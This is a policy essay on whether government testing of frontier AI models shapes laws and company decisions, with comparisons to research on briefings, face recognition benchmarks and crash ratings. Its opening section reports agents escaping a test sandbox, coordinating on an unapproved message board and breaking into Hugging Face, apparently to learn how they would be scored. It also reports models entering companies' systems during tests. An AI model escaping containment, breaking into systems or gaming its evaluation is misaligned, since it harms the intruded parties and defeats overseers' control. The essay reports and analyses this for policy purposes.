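In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the platform from which CAISI downloads Chinese models. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated had been using an unapproved message board to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. Anthropic then disclosed, as Rozen reported, that its own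 models had entered three companies' systems during tests.

Legislators reacted quickly. Baeza Garcia described the House bill of 23 July on shutting down risky models as a response to the break-in. No CAISI evaluation has led to a bill that fast. However, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, introduced that day, had published a draft with many of the same requirements seven weeks earlier. The break-in probably explains the Act's timing, and perhaps its emergency power to suspend a model, better than it explains the Act's other provisions.

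Trump ordered the administration's voluntary hacking tests in June and set the deadline himself, so they would probably have appeared in early August even without the disclosures. They look like a response because officials announced that they were ready only days after the disclosures. The clearest official consequence came in November, when California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

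The table applies the same conditions to the government findings and to the break-in.

| What happened, and what may have followed | Came first? | Deciders knew? | Deciders cited it? | Main rival explanation | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's exercise with Mythos, then EO 14409 | Unclear | Unclear | Not publicly | Anthropic's own disclosure | Unproven |
| CAISI's tests of Fable 5, then the end of export controls | Probably | Probably | Indirectly | Negotiations with Anthropic | Moderate |
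| CAISI's DeepSeek evaluations, then the federal ban | Yes | Probably | Apparently not | Data stored in China | Weak |
| CAISI's rating of Zhipu's model, then the House report | Yes, but after the inquiry began | Yes | Yes | Findings from a developer and other agencies | Moderate |
| Government tests of safeguards, then companies' repairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | None as good | Strong |
| Hugging Face break-in, then the House bill | Yes | Yes | Reportedly | The draft of June | Moderate |
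| Hugging Face break-in, then California's lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | None as good | Strong |

In these cases, government findings strongly influenced only companies, while the break-in strongly influenced a public authority. This fits the view that incidents affect policy more than evaluations do. An incident has a date and a victim, and a legislator can explain it in one sentence. A lawsuit also usually has to allege some harm, which an evaluation doesn't provide.

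One break-in is not much to generalise from, though, and people remember the incidents that had consequences. UK AISI's own incident that July led to tighter controls at the institute but no new law.

### Using an incident well

Defenders of government testing can reply that technical capacity helps officials respond sensibly once an incident has prompted them to act. After a break-in, someone has to work out what happened, whether it could happen again and which remedy would address the cause. Officials without that knowledge are likely to adopt whichever proposal is ready.

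The events of July partly support this. The agents escaped during a company's own test, so the most direct remedies are stronger isolation and closer monitoring of models inside the company. The procedure under EO 14409 tests only hacking ability, so a developer could put a model through all of it and still fail to contain that model in the next internal test.

Anthropic's changes followed more directly from its own incidents. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic expanded its monitoring of agents used internally and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. That wording would cover government testers, so an incident may have changed the terms on which CAISI and UK AISI get access.

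The June export controls are another example, since officials could ask CAISI to test the repair. Without testers, the government would have had to accept Anthropic's word or keep the controls in place.

This reply can become too convenient, because its defenders could credit capacity for any good response and blame a lack of it for every bad one. Measurements would make it more persuasive, such as how long officials take to publish a technical account of an incident and whether their remedy would have prevented it. The federal government would not score well for July, because the public had to rely on OpenAI and METR for the details. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that used to investigate major hacks.

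### Britain and the American states

Britain's technical capacity has not led directly to a frontier AI law. UK AISI is much larger than CAISI and publishes more, and Levi and colleagues describe the British government's role in evaluating models as more institutionalised than the American one. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful developers, but Parliament has passed no AI statute.

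Three American states have passed frontier AI laws without having a comparable testing body: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. Having its own testers is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to legislate.

After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics to study how the state should govern frontier models. They reviewed published evidence and drew lessons from the histories of tobacco, energy and the internet, but did not test any models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The law that Newsom signed three months later includes all three. By the conditions used above, there is a good case that the academics had at least moderate influence, although State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, was already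 pursuing similar rules before they began.

The comparison can't show that testing has no effect on legislation, because there are too few cases and they differ in many other ways. One party controls both California's legislature and its governorship, while most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes. State legislators may also have acted because Congress hadn't. The cases also aren't independent, because anyone in Sacramento or Albany can read what UK AISI publishes and use it without paying for a test.

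A successful testing body may even make legislation less likely. A British minister whose institute already gets unreleased models by agreement has less reason to use parliamentary time on a law that requires access, and companies may cooperate with the institute partly to keep access voluntary. If so, the lack of a statute would be a poor measure of the institute's influence. A better measure would be the flaws that developers fixed after British tests.

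The number of laws is also not a measure of their quality. California's law covers developers according to the computing power they use for training, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It mostly requires companies to publish their plans and report what goes wrong. A state can enforce much of this with lawyers and company records, but it would need testers to enforce a threshold based on measured hacking ability. States legislated without testers, but the lack of them probably limited the kinds of law they could write.

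## What research outside AI says about expertise and decisions

The AI cases are few and recent, and officials rarely explain what persuaded them. Researchers have better evidence from other fields, where they could give information to some officials and not to others. When they choose the recipients at random, any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the information rather than from other causes, which were hard to rule out in the AI cases.

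### Experiments on mayors, legislators and city departments

Brazilian mayors can change many local policies on their own authority. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,818 of them at a 2016 convention for mayors about to start a term. The researchers randomly selected 881 and invited them to a 45-minute session about studies of a simple policy, mailing taxpayers reminders to pay. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Interviewers phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later without knowing whose mayors had been invited.

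In the uninvited group, 32% of towns used reminders. Attending the session raised a town's chance of using them by about 10 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points. Because younger and better-educated mayors were more likely to attend, the researchers compared all the invited towns with all the uninvited ones, rather than attendees with non-attendees, and scaled up the difference to account for low attendance. Only 38% of those invited came, so a 10-point effect means about four extra towns using reminders for every hundred invited.

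The letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and the mayors heard about them from an association they trusted. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked just as well.

American state legislators responded to briefings too. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment in which a staffer from a legislature's veterans caucus briefed 76 members individually. Each member heard about four of 16 bills on veterans' affairs, chosen at random. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about and 8.1% of the others. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Zelizer called this a "relatively modest effect", roughly one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefings.

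One of the bills had a serious drafting error, which the staffer pointed out. About 93% of the members who had not heard about the error voted for the bill, compared with about 76% of those who had. This is weak evidence because it comes from one bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards, but it suggests that briefings can also discourage legislators from supporting a bad proposal.

Briefings also influenced legislators who did not attend them. LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019) summarises two experiments in which the effect on a briefed legislator's officemates was about 80% as large as the effect on the legislator. A small team of advisers in Congress might therefore influence more offices than it visits. *Limits of Lobbying* found in four experiments in two states that a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than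 professional lobbyists or a passionate member of the public did.

Cosponsoring a bill takes little effort, however, and a cosponsored bill is still far from becoming law. *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change* reports two later experiments by Zelizer, in which discussing bills in a bipartisan caucus doubled legislators' support but the bills rarely changed. His briefings also increased polarisation, because they mostly persuaded members who already leaned towards a bill.

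The most discouraging results come from governments that ran their own tests. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested new wording for letters and emails, for example to get more people to pay their bills on time. City staff had helped design the trials, so they had little reason to dismiss the evidence as impractical or as coming from elsewhere. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested wording in only 27% of cases.

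The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the versions that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had seemed to do harm. Whether the city already sent a similar letter mattered much more. Cities adopted the new wording in 67% of trials (14 of 21) when they did, but in only 12% (6 of 52) when the letter was new. Researchers and trial staff had expected a gap of 11 points, not 55. Somebody has to take responsibility for a new letter, which is harder than changing a paragraph in one that already goes out every month. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so they blame inertia more than money.

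Staff turnover may matter too. Cities adopted 33% of the results when the employee who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19% when that person had left. The sample is too small to rely heavily on this difference, but the difference is a reason to worry about a testing centre that had three directors or acting directors in a few months.

### How officials read a test result

Officials who receive a finding may still misread it. In theory, they should adjust their earlier estimate according to how reliable the new evidence is:

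new estimate = old estimate + k × (test result − old estimate), where k = V(old) / (V(old) + V(test))

V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, so it is larger when an estimate is less certain. Suppose an official thinks a new model can break into 20% of small utilities' networks, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a test then gives 40%. If the test's standard error is 5 points, k is 0.8 and the official should move to 36%. If it is 20 points, k is 0.2 and the official should move only to 24%. Somebody who ignores the test's precision might move to 30% in both cases.

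Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that policymakers, aid staff and researchers paid too little attention to confidence intervals and became too sure of themselves when they saw new results. Vivalt and Coville questioned 400 people, most of them at workshops or at the headquarters of two development banks. The participants estimated the effect of a programme, saw new results and then estimated it again. The range in which they thought the true effect lay was 31% narrower than it should have been.

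The participants also gave more weight to good news about a programme than to bad news. Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among Brazilian officials, although their estimate was imprecise for large studies. The finding about good news is therefore less secure than the one about precision, on which the two studies roughly agree. The Brazilian officials trusted larger studies more, but probably not by enough. Only about a fifth of Vivalt and Coville's participants were policymakers, and the main test of these biases used invented data. Still, people who go to workshops on evaluating programmes are probably better at reading statistics than most officials.

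Vivalt and Coville also found a partial remedy. People gave more weight to precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. An official may therefore learn more from reading that a model "reached the controls on 13 of 40 networks" than from "32.5%, with an interval of 18% to 47%", and CAISI could easily give both.

Very little of this research is about AI. DellaVigna and colleagues list one experiment that is, by Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2022), which involved AI training for 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan and measured their support for using AI in policy. The experiment has limited bearing on this question because officials can become keener on AI tools without getting better at judging the risks of a frontier model.

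Congress could supply better evidence by randomly choosing which members to brief on frontier AI bills. A useful experiment would have to cover several bills, as Zelizer's did, because the result from one bill would be too imprecise. Even if all 535 members took part and half were briefed, a difference in cosponsorship between 13% of the briefed members and 8% of the others would have a margin of error of about 5 points, as large as the difference itself.

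### Does a stronger legislature restrain a president?

These experiments test one piece of information at a time. To find out whether a permanent staff makes a difference, researchers have to use historical records, which are harder to interpret.

Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, counted presidents' executive orders from 1905 to 2013. They treat the mid-1940s as the point when Congress became able to check the president. By then it had its own auditor and research service, and a 1946 law gave its committees professional staff. Before 1945, presidents issued 55% more orders a year when the other party controlled at least one chamber. From 1945 on, they issued 10% fewer in the same situation. Bolton and Thrower's explanation is that a weak Congress writes vague laws, which leave a president room to act alone, while a Congress with enough staff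 can write detailed ones.

The researchers also replaced the 1945 dividing line with direct measures of capacity. LSE's *How spending more money on Congress helps check the President's executive power* summarises their finding that the more Congress spent on itself, the fewer orders presidents issued under divided government.

Presidents can also give instructions without executive orders, though. *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, by Kaufman and Rogowski, examines a much wider range of presidential directives from 1946 to 2020. Under divided government, presidents switched to memoranda and other documents that attract less attention and don't legally have to be published in the Federal Register. Across all types of directive, presidents issued more under divided government than under unified government. A capable Congress may therefore have changed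 the form of presidential action more than the amount. The data start after Congress had built up its staff, so they can't show whether presidents would have done even more without that buildup.

This matters for AI because Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 elections. Bolton and Thrower count a government as divided if the opposing party holds even one chamber, so by their definition the US government will be divided once the new Congress meets in January 2027. If Kaufman and Rogowski are right, the administration may make more of its AI policy through memoranda like the one of June 2026, which has a classified annex. Congress may also struggle to respond. *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* (Barber, Bolton and Thrower, 2019) argues that executives are freer to act alone when parties are polarised and majorities are narrow, because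 an opposed legislature has trouble retaliating under those conditions.

Benn (2025), in *Participatory unilateralism*, argues that congressional committees can also influence an order without a new law, by overseeing how agencies carry it out. A researcher interviewed by Tufts Now (2025) thought that courts were becoming a better check than Congress. In one small example of what courts can do, Protect Democracy sued and obtained 132 pages on the secret AI testing framework.

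### Why capacity and outcomes may share a cause

Congress expanded its staff partly because the Depression and the Second World War had made the executive branch much larger. The same events changed what presidents used executive orders for. Bolton and Thrower control for wars, inflation and federal spending, but most of the growth in capacity began in one period, when many other things were changing too.

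The problem is worse for comparisons between governments. Imagine 20 governments, half of them worried about AI. Each worried government has an 80% chance of hiring testers and, separately, an 80% chance of passing an AI law. For the others, both chances are 20%. On average, 68% of the governments with testers would pass a law, compared with 32% of those without. The testers would seem to double the chance of a law even though they had no effect on it.

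A change in capacity that happens for unrelated reasons gives better evidence. The legislature that Zelizer studied had earlier abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a wider reorganisation that had little to do with veterans. Afterwards, the share of veterans' bills that the typical House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, with no similar fall for other bills. Members presumably still cared about veterans, so losing a source of information is a plausible explanation. The federal staff cuts of 2025 could allow a similar study if some agencies lost their AI specialists for reasons unconnected with their AI policies.

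### NIST's tests of face recognition

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, long before it had a centre for frontier models. Developers volunteer their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers have never seen. It publishes the results under each developer's name. Companies give up more control in these tests than under CAISI's agreements, and many have accepted this because a good ranking helps them sell to governments.

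For the best-known report, published in December 2019, NIST ran 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. But the algorithms varied widely. Some developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, and some of the most accurate algorithms were also among the fairest.

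Members of Congress questioned NIST about the report at hearings in early 2020, but Congress passed no general law on face recognition. Cities had started to act before the report, including San Francisco, which banned its own agencies from using the technology in May 2019, seven months earlier. By then, independent researchers had already shown that commercial face analysis worked worst on darker-skinned women. In June 2020 IBM left the business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the software to police. The protests that month over the police killing of George Floyd explain the timing much better than a report from the previous winter. NIST's findings made the companies' position harder to defend, but probably had little influence on their decisions.

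Virginia gives a clearer example of influence. In 2021 it barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature authorised it. A 2022 law let them use it again, but only with software that had found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. Legislators could write this rule because a public test already existed, and a police department can check whether software qualifies by looking up its score. NIST can't stop a police force from buying anything, so the test could only have this effect through state law. The tests also helped Virginia loosen a restriction, a benefit that supporters of AI testing seldom mention.

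The rule has a common weakness of benchmarks, which is that test conditions differ from real use. Police often search with blurred images from security cameras, while many of NIST's test photographs are clear portraits. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed after software wrongly matched him to a poor-quality image. In a 2024 settlement, the police agreed not to arrest people based on a face recognition result alone. As with frontier AI, an incident and a lawsuit led to a restriction that years of accuracy tests had not produced.

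### Crash tests and star ratings

US law sets minimum standards for how well a new car must protect its occupants. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also runs a separate programme, which began with 1979 models, to show buyers which cars do better than the minimum. The agency buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't submit a specially strengthened one. In the early years it crashed them into a wall at 35 miles per hour, when the legal test used 30. The extra speed raised the energy of the crash by 36%, because energy rises with the square of speed.

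The agency first published technical measurements, which few car buyers could interpret, and replaced them with star ratings in the 1990s. In 2005 Congress ordered manufacturers to put the ratings on new cars' window stickers. Carmakers don't have to earn five stars, but they advertise them and design cars to get them. By the mid-2000s nearly every new model earned four or five stars in the frontal test, so the agency made the ratings tougher starting with the 2011 model year.

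In a 1994 study of head-on collisions between two cars, the agency found that a belted driver in a car with a good score was roughly a fifth less likely to die than one in a car with a poor score. This suggests the test measured something useful, but it doesn't prove that publishing the scores made cars safer. Over the same period, federal rules required manufacturers to add automatic seat belts or airbags, more people wore seat belts, and engineers learned from earlier designs.

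Crash tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, help to separate the effect of publishing results from the effect of legal requirements. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. No federal standard required cars to pass it. Only three of the first 11 cars performed acceptably, and manufacturers then redesigned many models. In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did equally well. The manufacturers had strengthened the side for which the institute published results, which is strong evidence that publication changed their designs. The difference between the two sides also shows that companies may improve a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

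A legal minimum is still necessary for manufacturers and buyers who don't care about ratings. It also protects people who have no say in the purchase, such as passengers. Ratings are even more limited for AI, because the victims of a hacking attack don't choose the attacker's model.

### When information changed decisions, and whether this holds for AI

Information had the most effect when acting on it took little money or effort. A reminder letter costs a town very little, and a cosponsor only has to sign a form. Some AI decisions are similar. CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CISA can warn network operators without asking Congress for money. Delaying a frontier model is far more expensive for its developer, so research on tax letters can't show how a company would respond to a finding that called for a delay. Redesigning a car is also expensive,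 but manufacturers do it every few years anyway and can include a safety improvement when they do.

Someone also has to be ready to act on a finding. The mayors could adopt the letters themselves, and the cities mostly used results that fitted a letter they already sent. In AI, an engineer responsible for safeguards can similarly act on a test result, as can an agency with a purchase to approve. But nobody in government has a clear duty to decide what to do about a dangerous model before its release. Officials used export controls in June 2026, but those rules were written for another purpose. DellaVigna and colleagues' results suggest that attaching AI tests to existing routines, such as security approval for federal cloud services, would do more than producing stronger evidence and hoping someone uses it.

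Clear thresholds make a result easier to use. A Virginia police department can tell whether software reached 98%, and a car buyer can count stars. EO 14409 has a threshold for hacking ability, but the threshold is secret and meeting it leads only to a voluntary procedure. It may still help NSA staff make consistent decisions. For biological weapons, there is no agreed public score above which a model is too dangerous to release, partly because a capability score is not a forecast of harm.

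The table applies these conditions, and the publication of results, to six decisions about AI.

| Decision | Cheap? | Someone ready to decide? | Clear threshold? | Public results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer repairs a safeguard | Usually | Yes | Yes, the attack works or it doesn't | Sometimes, after the repair |
| CISA warns network operators | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Agencies stop buying a Chinese model | Fairly | Yes | No | Yes, for several models |
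| A developer delays a release | No | Yes | Partly, and the government's is secret | Rarely |
| Commerce restricts a model through export controls | No | Yes | None published | Rarely |
| Congress passes a law on frontier models | No | No | No | Partly |

Government findings have so far had the clearest effect on the decisions near the top. But the DeepSeek ban shows that officials can rely mainly on other evidence even when they have a ready procedure and public test results.

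Evaluators don't always need to publish their findings, since developers fixed their safeguards after private reports. Publication matters most when many separate people or organizations could act on the findings, as with car buyers and police departments. This is also true of companies that use AI, many of which would like to know which models an attacker can most easily turn against their customers. CAISI has published such figures for DeepSeek, but a bank choosing between two American models can't look up a federal security rating for either.
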